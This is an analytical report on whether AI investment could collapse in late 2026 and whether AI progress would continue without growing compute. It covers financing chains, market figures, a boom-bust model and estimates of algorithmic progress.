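Release frequency coincides with progress, but a count of all releases is nearly useless because it includes models that don't advance the frontier, such as the 50 that failed to beat GPT-4. Counting only record-setting models is more informative. In the ECI data, six models set records among reasoning models in the year from September 2024, and seven more did so between October 2025 and early June 2026. Even this count can mislead if companies release smaller improvements more often. A change of leader is weaker evidence of progress than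 a count of records. Claude Fable 5.2 recently overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a rival index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, but a one-point difference can be enough to change the leader.

Publications lag behind progress because researchers write papers after they get results, and reviewers then take months. Companies also keep some of their best work secret, so a fall in publications could mean more secrecy. Conference attendance probably rises and falls with funding, or slightly after it, because employers pay for the travel. Attendance has little connection with progress. At AAAI, it collapsed after 1986, while speech recognition kept improving.

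Job postings should fall before progress slows, because companies advertise for researchers well before those researchers produce anything. Postings are also among the first things a worried company cuts. But they could fall because AI systems had taken over more of the research, in which case progress would be speeding up.

New computing capacity may be a better leading indicator. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions of capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5 times a year since then. GPT-4 was released in March 2023 and no model beat it that year. The faster progress came in 2024, after the surge in capacity. This is only one case, and METR is confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute.

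In *AI #196*, thezvi notes that OpenAI has proposed another early measure, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text in the first stage of training. OpenAI published its models' past perplexity and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity doesn't depend on a fixed set of questions that models could eventually all answer, and a company can measure it before a model is ready for release. But it misses whatever a model learns in later stages of training, including much of the reasoning that accelerated progress after 2024.

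Business adoption lags furthest behind what models can do. Companies need time to buy a system, connect it to their own software and retrain their staff, so many are still learning to use abilities that models have had for a year or more. Personal use can also grow quickly. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. Business and personal use could both keep rising for years after the best systems stop improving.

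## How spending on AI could collapse

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are spending record amounts on capital expenditure because they expect customers to pay for AI. For years they funded this spending from profits, but they have since begun to borrow, and chipmakers have begun to finance the companies that buy their chips. A problem with customer demand, profits, borrowing or chipmaker financing becomes a funding collapse only if it leads to far fewer orders for chips and data centres.

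### From expected revenue to cancelled orders

Spending on AI depends on forecasts of what customers will pay. Shortly before markets turned in October, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo put the yearly operating cash flow of the technology companies that supply AI at about $2.4 trillion by 2028, twice the 2025 figure. Analysts who cover the customers, which are companies in all the other industries, expected much more modest growth for them. Delo's *Umetna inteligenca pretresa borze* quotes Slok's conclusion that either the customers will make far more money than their analysts expect, or the forecasts for the suppliers are too high.

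People in AI have a poor record of meeting their own target dates. The study of 914 companies that Huxiu published also collected 239 public promises with a target year. Of the 124 whose outcome it lists, 13 were kept on time, 5 were kept late and 17 were partly kept. The other 89 remain unfulfilled. Elon Musk made 78 of the 239, mostly about self-driving cars and robots, so the sample is lopsided. The study argues that optimistic timetables bring in money before the technology is ready. If the technology is late, somebody has to keep funding it until it is ready.

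The big companies could afford to wait for returns as long as they paid for data centres out of profits. But Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, reports that the European Central Bank found that free cash flow (the cash a business generates minus its capital spending) turned negative in 2026 for most of the American hyperscalers.

Borrowing fills much of the gap. Mint's *AI revenues are growing fast, but not fast enough* (2026) said in July that America's biggest technology companies had already borrowed more than $400 billion that year. *The Cracks*, a post on an investor's blog called hottakeoftheday, puts debt at 32% of the capex funding of the four companies and Oracle, up from 9% in the 2024 fiscal year. Those percentages are rough, because the post's total for the five, just over $690 billion, is probably based on older numbers. The four alone were forecasting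 about $730 billion by the end of October. Morgan Stanley expected nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt worldwide in 2026, more than double the year before, and Huxiu estimates more than $680 billion. Companies are also selling shares, and Alphabet raised $84.75 billion that way in June.

Suppliers also help fund AI spending. Tunguz (2025) describes vendor financing, in which a supplier lends customers the money to buy its products. The AI deals also use shares and guarantees. Global Finance's *The Circle Game* reports that Microsoft and Nvidia put about $15 billion into Anthropic, which will spend about $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud services and Nvidia's chips. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy AMD shares at a nominal price, and OpenAI will use AMD's chips. In the largest deal between OpenAI and a chipmaker covered in UBS's *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?*,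 Nvidia would provide up to $100 billion for computing that would take about $500 billion of capex to build.

Nvidia has taken on some of its customers' risk. It guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on a data centre campus in Ohio for OpenAI. It also agreed to buy, until 2032, any capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. CoreWeave is the best known of the "neoclouds", companies that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out. Such guarantees reassure lenders, but they would cost Nvidia most when demand for computing is weak and its own chip sales are falling. Morningstar doubts that Nvidia would push unwanted chips on OpenAI or CoreWeave to meet a sales target, partly because Nvidia would have to pay for whatever CoreWeave couldn't use.

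A disappointment can spread through this system by raising the cost of borrowing. A hypothetical company that borrows $10 billion for equipment that lasts five years has to earn $2 billion a year to replace the equipment, plus the interest. In the first year, the interest is $600 million at 6% and $1.6 billion at 16%. At the higher rate, the company needs about 38% more income from the same equipment, before paying for electricity or staff.

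In October, the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031, the yearly return to someone buying them at the market price, rose above 16%, according to Minevich (2026) in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*. He also cites a Reuters figure of nearly 63% for the chance that CoreWeave defaults within five years. Such figures usually come from the price of insuring the debt, and they tend to be higher than the true chance of default because insurers also charge for bearing the risk.

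The neoclouds have passed the pressure on to their customers. They now ask some start-ups to pay as much as half of a contract in advance, as three people told Newcomer's *VC Funding Keeps Flowing*. Until recently they often asked for nothing. A start-up that can't find the money orders less computing, the neocloud then orders fewer chips, and the chipmaker has less to invest in its customers. Each step can fail separately:

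| Step | How it could break | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected revenue | Customers find AI isn't worth the price, or price cuts outrun growth in use | Forecasts for suppliers and for customers don't fit together |
| Profits | Capex exceeds the cash coming in | Free cash flow negative at most hyperscalers |
| Debt | Lenders demand much higher yields or refuse | CoreWeave has stopped selling ordinary bonds |
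| Supplier deals | Chipmakers stop investing, or have to pay on their guarantees | Nvidia says it will be more selective |
| Orders | Buyers cancel or postpone | Nvidia's sales and forecasts still rising |

### The case for a collapse

David Cahn, an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia, has for several years tracked who in the AI supply chain bears the risk that customers won't want all the computing that companies have built. In 2024, Cahn wrote in *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War* that the big technology companies were taking on as much of this risk as they could. A year later, in *Circular Deals & Supply Chain Dynamics*, Cahn (2025) argued that they were passing it to neoclouds and chip companies. A neocloud that borrowed to build a data centre may not survive if it sits empty, whereas Microsoft can write off the loss.

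*Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (Cahn, 30 November 2026) calls the level of capex unsustainable and the fall in share prices "probably just the beginning". Cahn's best argument is that most AI start-ups can't survive by cutting costs, as many software companies did when funding became scarce in 2022. The software companies cut staff until they broke even. Most AI start-ups have few staff and spend almost everything on chips, and if they stop spending on chips, they have nothing to sell. Cahn expects them either to raise money at much lower valuations or to go bankrupt.

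A glut of chips would, however, help start-ups that rent them by the hour, because lower rental prices would cut their main cost. But neoclouds demand money in advance, and a customer who has already paid for half a contract gains little from a later fall in prices.

Cahn also doubts that investors will step in to buy cheaply. He says many venture funds spent their whole budgets in 2026 and their backers may not hurry to give more. A shortage of funding could hurt AI companies quickly. According to Huxiu, the typical AI company in 2026 raised money again after seven months, compared with 15 months in 2021. Some surely raised early because investors were eager, not because they had run out of money, so the shorter interval exaggerates how many would be in trouble after a year without new funding.

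Cahn expects the technology to do well. He lists chip design, circuit boards and battery research among the areas where AI has recently improved, though his firm has backed one of his examples, Form Energy. So he is predicting a fall in funding without a slowdown in progress.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, argued in 2023 that AI labs all train similar models on similar data, so none can keep a lead, competition pushes prices down and profits stay small. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, says this has happened. He cites a report that one family of Claude models cost $10 billion to develop, and says no one has shown that OpenAI, Anthropic or CoreWeave is profitable, apart from one quarter at Anthropic that he attributes partly to subsidies from Musk.

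Marcus concedes that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. The delay was expensive for anyone who bet on his view. Nvidia shares cost $22 in early 2023, and even their lowest close in November 2026 was more than five times that. His argument explains why laboratories might never earn back their costs, but not when investors will stop covering the losses.

Official bodies have become much more worried too. Huxiu counts 58 public warnings of an AI bubble from central banks, international organisations and investment firms in 2025 and 2026, against fewer than ten in the previous decade. These institutions read one another's reports, so the count is weak evidence. The ECB's argument is more useful because it applies even if AI transforms the economy. The bank cites forecasts that America's biggest technology companies could spend about $5.5 trillion on capital investment by 2030,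 and warns that a boom funded by debt may still end in overbuilding and losses for lenders. Many telecoms companies of the 1990s went bankrupt even though they were right about the internet.

### The case against

The most direct argument against a collapse is that customers are using the data centres. In June, Josh Tobin, a co-founder of the AI laboratory Recursive, said that "all GPUs are essentially sold out" and that people were reserving these AI chips 6 to 18 months ahead (Newcomer, *CVAI London*). The big companies' cloud businesses were still growing in their late October results (Investing News Network, 2026). In the telecoms boom, by contrast, companies laid cable that nobody used for years. But some of the demand comes from customers who are spending investors' money. Tobin's laboratory had raised $650 million and was looking for places to spend it.

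Revenue is growing quickly as well. Fireworks, which runs AI models for other businesses, reported just over $1 billion in annualised revenue in the summer. But Marcus's objection is about profit, and higher sales don't answer it if each sale costs more than it brings in. More reassuringly, the ECB found that the hyperscalers' earnings had so far broadly kept pace with expectations.

Those companies also have reasons to keep spending even when the returns look doubtful. Lu Zhang of the venture firm Fusion Fund told Investing News Network that computing has become so important that none of them can risk a competitor controlling it, so they have to invest. That supports the view that spending will last, but it isn't evidence that the spending will be profitable.

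If a lender gets nervous, AI companies could raise money elsewhere. Bryan Routledge, a finance professor at Carnegie Mellon, points out in Global Finance's *AI's Financial Circle Game* that venture capital and private equity are much bigger than in the late 1990s. He thinks suppliers may also be good backers because they understand the technology.

Governments also have a stake in AI spending. At a Washington conference in March, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, endorsed industrial policy as an answer to competition with China. Newcomer's *Silicon Valley Learns to Love the Government* describes building AI data centres as part of the mission that speakers there supported. According to Quartz, utilities have rewritten their plans around the data centres and sovereign funds have publicly endorsed them, so a company that backs out faces political consequences.

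The American economy now depends heavily on AI spending. *It's Already Happening* (Waters, 2026) cites government figures in which AI-related spending added 1.52 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew by 2%. This overstates AI's contribution, because much of the equipment is imported and imports are subtracted when growth is calculated. Even so, the dependence gives any government a strong reason to prevent a sudden stop, though how much the US government would pay to do so is unknown.

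People in the industry have become less confident. In June, 56% of the 57 people surveyed at a Newcomer event in London thought AI was in a bubble, and only 5% thought it was about to burst. At another Newcomer event in November, 80% saw a bubble, which they thought likely to deflate in 2027 or later. The audiences differed, so the size of the change is uncertain.

The case against a collapse is much stronger for the four biggest spenders than for neoclouds and start-ups. If the four kept spending at the same rate and everyone else stopped, total spending would halve only if everyone else had been spending at least as much as the four combined. A wave of neocloud bankruptcies would therefore not be enough to halve the total. The four would have to cut spending too, and lenders can't easily force them to.

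Shareholders might push companies to cut AI spending. Richard Saperstein of the investment firm Treasury Partners told Reuters that slower spending could free up cash at the hyperscalers, and hottakeoftheday thinks investors would love a cut. If share prices began to rise whenever a company lowered its capital spending forecast, other companies would have a strong reason to do the same.

### A model of booms and busts

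Investment can rise and crash without any outside shock, at least in theory. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, show this with three quantities: the supply of a product (x), the demand for it (y) and investment in it (z). Each has an equation for its rate of change, which a prime marks:

- **Supply:** x′ = bz − dx. Investment adds to supply at the rate b, and existing supply falls away at the rate d.
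- **Demand:** y′ = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy. Demand recovers at the rate r until it reaches u, the capacity of the market. Sales, αxy, use it up. They are larger when supply and demand are both large, as in the equations biologists use for predators and prey.
- **Investment:** z′ = αxy − cz. Sales attract investment, and old investment fades at the rate c.

For simplicity, Roman and Bertolotti use one number, α, for both how readily supply meets demand and how strongly sales attract investment. With their values for the other parameters, including a market capacity of 100, the product dies out if α is below 0.001, because investment is too weak to sustain any supply. If α is between 0.001 and about 0.0051, the market settles into a steady state. At α = 0.005, for example, demand settles at cd/(bα) = 20.

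When α is above about 0.0051, the model never settles and instead cycles between booms and busts. Strong sales attract investment, which takes time to turn into supply. By the time that supply arrives, much of the demand has been used up, so sales and investment fall. Supply then shrinks, demand recovers, and the next boom begins. The paper's baseline value of α is 0.005, just below the threshold for these cycles.

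The full model links ten technologies in a network, each with about five neighbours. A fourth equation lets a technology's market capacity grow when demand for its neighbours exceeds demand for the technology itself:

u′ = σ × max(0, neighbours' demand − own demand)

The diffusion rate σ sets how strongly progress in one technology enlarges the market for another. Capacity in the model can grow but never shrink. With α at 0.001, the network settles when σ is 0.001 but goes through irregular booms and busts when σ is 0.005. A single market starts to cycle only when α is about five times as high. The formula for that threshold divides by market size, u, which helps explain the difference. If related technologies enlarge a market from 100 to about 500, cycles can start at an α of 0.001 instead of 0.005, so a stable market can become unstable as it grows.

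Roman and Bertolotti call these booms and busts chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes. They ran the model twice with initial demand differing by 0.01, and the two paths soon separated. In the chaotic case, each boom tends to be larger than the last, and demand eventually collapses to zero. In networks where a few technologies have most of the links, this happens at lower values of α and σ.

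The models were compared with three kinds of data. In long-run figures for microprocessors, some measures level off while others continue to grow. Data on language models resemble the early, rising part of a curve that later levels off. The boom-and-bust pattern comes from 6.1 million sales of non-fungible tokens (NFTs), digital certificates of ownership, between June 2017 and April 2021. All three comparisons are of general shape, and the equations were not fitted to figures for AI investment.

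The model can't give a date or a probability for an AI winter. Its time steps don't correspond to months or years, and Roman and Bertolotti, who call it "not predictive in a temporal sense", chose the values to show typical behaviour. Forecasting with it would require measuring α and σ for AI, and both can lie on either side of a threshold. Even then, chaos would make the timing of a particular bust very sensitive to errors in the data.

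The equations also leave out the financing chain, including debt, interest rates and share prices, and investment follows actual sales instead of expected ones. In the model, supply uses up demand, which suits a games console better than a service that a business needs every day. The model makes it more plausible that heavy investment could cause its own bust, but it doesn't show whether AI investment has passed the danger point.

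### The fall of autumn 2026

The American stock market peaked on 6 October, but investors had already been nervous for months. Shares in the biggest AI companies fell 15% between June and late July, and AI shares fell again in September after leading executives called for slower development. In mid-October a chart of CoreWeave's rising bond yields spread on social media and set off selling around the world. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia over the scandal on 11 November (some accounts say the 12th). On the 17th the company reported sales and forecasts well above expectations, and its shares rose briefly before falling.

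Anthropic's flotation came on 19 November. The underwriters had set a price of $83 a share, above the planned range, and the first shares changed hands at $111.50, which valued the company at close to $2 trillion. They closed that day at $97.17. The worst of the selling came on the 20th:

| | Earlier level | 20 November | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 7,818.93 (6 October) | 6,910.39 | 11.6% |
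| Nasdaq Composite | Its October high | 22,617.73 | About 18% |
| Nasdaq-100 | Its high | Lowest point of the day | 20% |
| Nvidia | $239.24 (6 October) | $125.53 | 47.5% |
| Anthropic | $111.50 (opening trade) | $88.91 | 20.3% |

Several of these prices come from *$6 Trillion Gone in Five Days* (Waters, 2026), which declares the bubble dead. The Nvidia prices come from hottakeoftheday, who had earlier bet against the company. News reports agree with both on the main points. Croucher, in Newsweek, gives the same 10% weekly fall in the Nasdaq, its steepest since 2020, and Investing News Network confirms that the Nasdaq-100 was briefly 20% below its high. NDTV Profit (2026) puts the Composite's fall at 18%, while Delo puts it at a fifth.

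Shares in chip and cloud companies fell most. American chipmakers had their worst week since 2001, according to Delo. Nvidia fell 14% on the 20th, after Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, was examining its accounts. Newcomer's *After Anthropic Euphoria* reports that AMD lost almost 10% after the short-seller Hunterbrook accused it of propping up its own customers. AMD said the reports misrepresented its business. Short-sellers profit when shares fall, so Hunterbrook had reason to want a lower price. In the six months to 13 November, CoreWeave's shares fell 54% and Oracle's fell 35%.

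Nobody has a complete explanation for the timing. Nvidia's scandal clearly mattered, but its results were good and the whole market fell. Delo rejects the idea that investors were merely selling other shares to buy Anthropic's, because Anthropic's shares fell too. It thinks investors had begun to ask seriously who would ever profit from AI.

Valuations changed more than forecasts did. In late November, investors paid less than 20 times the profit that analysts expected Nasdaq companies to make in the next 12 months, down from over 30 times a year earlier. The Nasdaq Composite was only 2.7% below its level at the start of the year, so expected profits must have risen by roughly half in the meantime.

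Stocks soon recovered part of the loss. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and the company's shares rose sharply that day. The Nasdaq-100 dropped again within days, but the S&P 500 still had its best week since April 2025. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price around 25 November. By 1 December they were up about 14%, according to Investing News Network, apparently measured from the offer price.

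### Capex, venture funding and revenue

None of the four companies is known to have cut its capex plans because of the fall in share prices. Their latest forecasts date from the end of October, before the worst of the fall, and the next are due in late January or early February 2027. Nvidia's strong sales forecast on 17 November suggests that customers were still ordering, but it is only a forecast, made three days before the market's worst day.

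Lenders have reacted faster. In August, large Wall Street firms promised some $500 billion in loans for data centres, but by 18 November they had not paid out any of it, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Newcomer cites. CoreWeave will now borrow against its customers' contracts instead of selling ordinary bonds. Its banks began selling one such loan, backed by a contract with Meta, on 30 November. The loan should get a much better credit rating than CoreWeave's own debt, because lenders are relying on Meta to pay. Companies can therefore still borrow to build computing capacity that a rich customer has promised to rent, but a neocloud that builds before it has customers will find it much harder to borrow.

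Venture funding is harder to interpret. Minevich cites a tracking site that puts global AI funding at $239.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $153.1 billion in the second and $103.3 billion in the third. This 57% fall came before shares peaked in October, so the market fall can't have caused it. A few very large rounds early in the year could explain much of the drop. The three quarters still total $495.5 billion, more than Stanford HAI's figure for private investment in all of 2025, although the two sources may count different deals.

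Newcomer found no general fall in private valuations by 25 November, though one investor saw some weakness among the youngest companies. Sierra, which makes AI customer-service agents, had just raised over $1 billion at a valuation of $30 billion. Newcomer's sources disagree with Cahn about how much money the funds have left. The co-founder of a large AI start-up said they had plenty, but Cahn works at a fund and is in a better position to know.

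Even a serious downturn would take time to reach start-ups. One founder told Newcomer that public markets have to stay weak for about nine months before venture investors change their behaviour, because it takes that long for them to start doubting that they can raise their next fund. Counting from October 2026, that would be the summer of 2027. This is one person's estimate, based on the 2022 slump, and today's start-ups need more money more often, so they might feel a downturn sooner.

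Nothing suggests that the labs' revenue has fallen, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had. OpenAI remains private and can choose when to publish its figures. Anthropic now has to report every quarter, so its next few reports will be the best public test of Marcus's claim about missing profits.

### Which definitions the fall meets

| Rule | Met by early December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Yearly AI investment down 50% | No. Capex in 2026 is heading for a record |
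| Two-part rule: funding collapse | No. 2027 is the earliest year that could count |
| Two-part rule: progress slowdown | No. The ECI record rose on 9 November |
| Magnificent Seven fund down 35% in ten trading days | Almost certainly not |
| Nasdaq-100 down 15% in 2026, if major media blame a bursting AI bubble | The fall, yes. The blame is for the market's creator to judge |
| Press calls it a burst, plus lower share prices or venture funding | Not yet |
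| Relevant shares down 30% before the midterm elections | Depends on the shares |
| People commonly call it a winter | Too early to tell |

The rule that depends on press wording could still be met in early 2027. Nvidia was more than 30% below its peak by 17 November, so if it and two other leading AI stocks stayed that low, the required three months would end in mid-February. The alternative condition is only half met, because by Minevich's figures venture capital funding has fallen for two quarters but valuations have not.

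The answer to the elections question depends on which company is counted. Nvidia's share price seems to have fallen by more than 30% only after voting day on 3 November, in the turmoil around Huang's resignation. CoreWeave's had probably fallen far enough by then, and the question is worded loosely enough that CoreWeave could count.

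## Whether progress would continue after a funding collapse

If spending on AI collapsed, the data centres would still exist, and researchers would still know how to train models. The pace of AI progress would then depend on how much of the recent improvement came from adding computing power every year, and on whether AI systems could do enough of the research to make up for losing those additions.

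### Yearly spending and the machines it leaves

Each year's spending adds to the machines that companies already own. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capex in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, or $1,135 billion over the two years. If they spent only half the 2026 amount in 2027, $362 billion, that two-year total would still grow by about 32%.

Wear reduces that figure. If all the equipment lasted five years and a fifth of it was retired each year, $227 billion of the third year's spending would replace old machines, and the stock would grow by about 12%. Falling chip prices have the opposite effect, because a dollar buys more computing each year. Capex also pays for much besides AI chips, such as buildings and power equipment. If money were short, a company could put off new buildings and spend what it had on chips for those already built.

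Counting chips directly avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's cumulative AI computing capacity at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. If additions keep growing about 2.5-fold a year, the pace Epoch AI has found since 2024, the latest year's additions make up about 60% of total capacity. If additions then fell by half the next year, total capacity would still grow, but by 30% instead of 150%.

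A laboratory's computing supply could grow faster or slower than the world's. Leading laboratories use only part of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so a laboratory with enough money could take over capacity from weaker companies. But it would have to keep paying for that capacity, and in a funding collapse it could run out of cash even if the data centres it rents survive. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023.

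### How much comes from algorithms

A better algorithm lets a company train an equally good model with less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year. If compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold in a year, effective compute grows 15-fold.

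If training compute stopped growing, effective compute would grow threefold a year instead of 15-fold, and progress would continue at about 41% of its former rate. Capability scores tend to rise by a similar amount each time effective compute doubles, so the rate of progress depends on the number of doublings per year. That number would fall from about 3.9 to about 1.6.

Cunningham and colleagues' estimates can be roughly converted into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with each doubling of compute adding about 4.5 points. Growth of 15-fold a year would then add nearly 18 points a year, close to the 16 a year that the index has gained since late 2023. Threefold growth would add about 7, which is below the threshold of 8 points a year, so two years of frozen training compute would meet the progress condition of the two-part rule.

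The result depends on the threefold figure, and researchers disagree widely about it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three sources that agree on roughly three to four times a year, one of which is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives 3.5 from METR's data, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. Ho has since raised his best guess to ten, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which also covers the later stages of training. The estimates he reviewed run from 1.1 to 300 when their error ranges are included.

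*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a still higher central estimate. It tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. That rate probably overstates what a leading laboratory could achieve with frozen compute, because a developer who is catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho describes, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, but someone had to train the larger model first.

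The table shows how fast progress would continue under these estimates if training compute had been growing fivefold a year and then stopped:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Basis | Share of former rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | Bottom of the range Ho reviewed | 6% |
| 2 times | Bottom of Ho's own interval | 30% |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 41% |
| 3.5 times | Whitfill and colleagues | 44% |
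| 10 times | Ho's best guess, 2026 | 59% |
| 50 times | Top of Ho's own interval | 71% |
| 60 times | MIRI, catch-up progress | 72% |

More than half of the old rate of progress would remain only if algorithms improved more than fivefold a year. Even if they improved 60-fold a year, more than a quarter of the old rate would be lost.

In at least one recent case, AI progressed without a larger training run. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 and concentrated on the later stages of training, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. But OpenAI's total computing power was still growing fast at the time, so this case doesn't show what a company could do if that growth stopped.

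### Whether algorithms improve without more compute

All the shares in the table assume that algorithms would keep improving at their old rate after compute stopped growing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give a good reason to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed improvements from small language models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed to perform equally well. Together, the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, whereas Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

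Most of the missing gain may come from improvements that save more compute as models get larger. The main one is the transformer, the network design that replaced the older LSTM in 2017. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the compute typical of notable models in 2023 and estimated that switching to early transformers reduced the compute needed at that scale by a factor of 352. On a logarithmic scale, this switch and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct.

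So a company that trains larger transformers every year can seem to be finding better algorithms when it is mostly getting more out of an old one. If it stopped scaling up, the gain from using the old algorithm at larger scale would stop. Removing 88% of a threefold yearly gain, again measured in logarithms, leaves a gain of about 1.14-fold, and the 41% in the earlier example falls to 5%.

The 5% is probably too low. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 77 even at 2017 levels of compute, so another invention of that importance would help a company whose compute was frozen. It might be harder to find, though, because an idea that helps only in large models can look unimpressive in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues also experimented on very small models and extrapolated over a roughly 100,000-fold range of compute to reach the scale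 of 2023. Ho and colleagues, who studied published models instead of running experiments, found little sign that improvements had grown with scale.

Better training data may explain much of the rest. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that laboratories have gained more from data than from new algorithms. He points out that Scale AI and Surge AI, which prepare training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from big laboratories as far as he could tell. Ho thinks data is the better explanation for progress in the year before his post, when training compute grew little. If they are right, progress would be easier to sustain after a collapse, because data costs laboratories much less than chips do, though it still costs billions.

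Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training of models it released, with the rest going into experiments and other training. A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips could therefore train a much larger model by running fewer experiments, but it would probably then find fewer improvements for the next model.

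How much a chip shortage would slow progress depends on whether researchers can replace experiments with thought. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu express this as an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If it is above 1, enough extra researchers, human or AI, can make up for a lack of compute. If it is below 1, that lack eventually limits progress however many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

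### Forecasts under slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that experiments are the only thing limiting algorithmic progress. Their equation for the yearly improvement in algorithms, A′, is

A′ = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the current efficiency of algorithms, E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and k is a constant. A larger β means that new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. When E grows at a steady rate, A settles into steady growth as well, at λ/β times that rate. A model's time horizon depends on A multiplied by training compute. If compute of both kinds grows half as fast, the time horizon therefore also grows half as fast.

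The equation shows what might happen to algorithms if experiments stopped growing. Suppose, for illustration, that β is 1 and that algorithms have been improving threefold a year. With E frozen, A′ is constant, so algorithms gain the same amount every year instead of multiplying. After three years they would be about 4.3 times as efficient as at the start, compared with 27 times on the old trend. If training compute were frozen too, progress would continue but keep slowing, running at 27% of its former rate in the first year, 16% in the second and 11% in the third.

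Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their theory on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. Time horizons rose fairly regularly with training compute over about four orders of magnitude, although the gains seemed to taper off among the largest models. This supports the link between training compute and time horizons, but it doesn't test the more doubtful assumption that only experiments limit algorithmic progress. When they included human researchers as another input to that progress, halving the growth of compute still reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45%.

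They then applied the theory to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, models would reach a one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. If the tapering among the largest models is real, the delays would be longer, with a one-week horizon at 50% coming seven years late instead of two.

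These dates are outdated because the forecast extends the seven-month doubling time that METR measured from 2019 to 2025, and METR has since found much faster growth. Whitfill and colleagues' proportional rule is more useful. If additions of new chips fell by half, so that the world's stock grew by 30% in a year instead of 150%, and research compute followed the stock, the logarithmic growth rate of compute would fall to 29% of its former value. Under the rule, a time horizon that had been doubling every four months would then double about every 14 months. OpenAI projected only a slowdown in compute growth, so a collapse in spending would slow progress more than the forecast shows.

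### AI systems that do AI research

Whitfill and colleagues' rule would fail if AI systems could do research well enough to make up for a shortage of new chips. Laboratories already report large gains. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the company says its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues, who collected these figures, think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, merged very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days, up from 2% a year earlier.

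Such gains are different from what Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. Their test for one comes close to asking whether progress could speed up after a funding collapse. It follows a single improvement around a loop:

1. A 1% gain in the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's ECI score by about 0.065 points.
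2. The better model makes researchers more productive.
3. The additional research produces further gains in efficiency. On their estimates, 1% more research effort eventually produces about 1% more efficiency.

For the loop to sustain itself, each gain of 0.065 ECI points must increase research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was still hard to detect. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point added about 9%. AI assistance would then slow the decline after a freeze but could not stop it.

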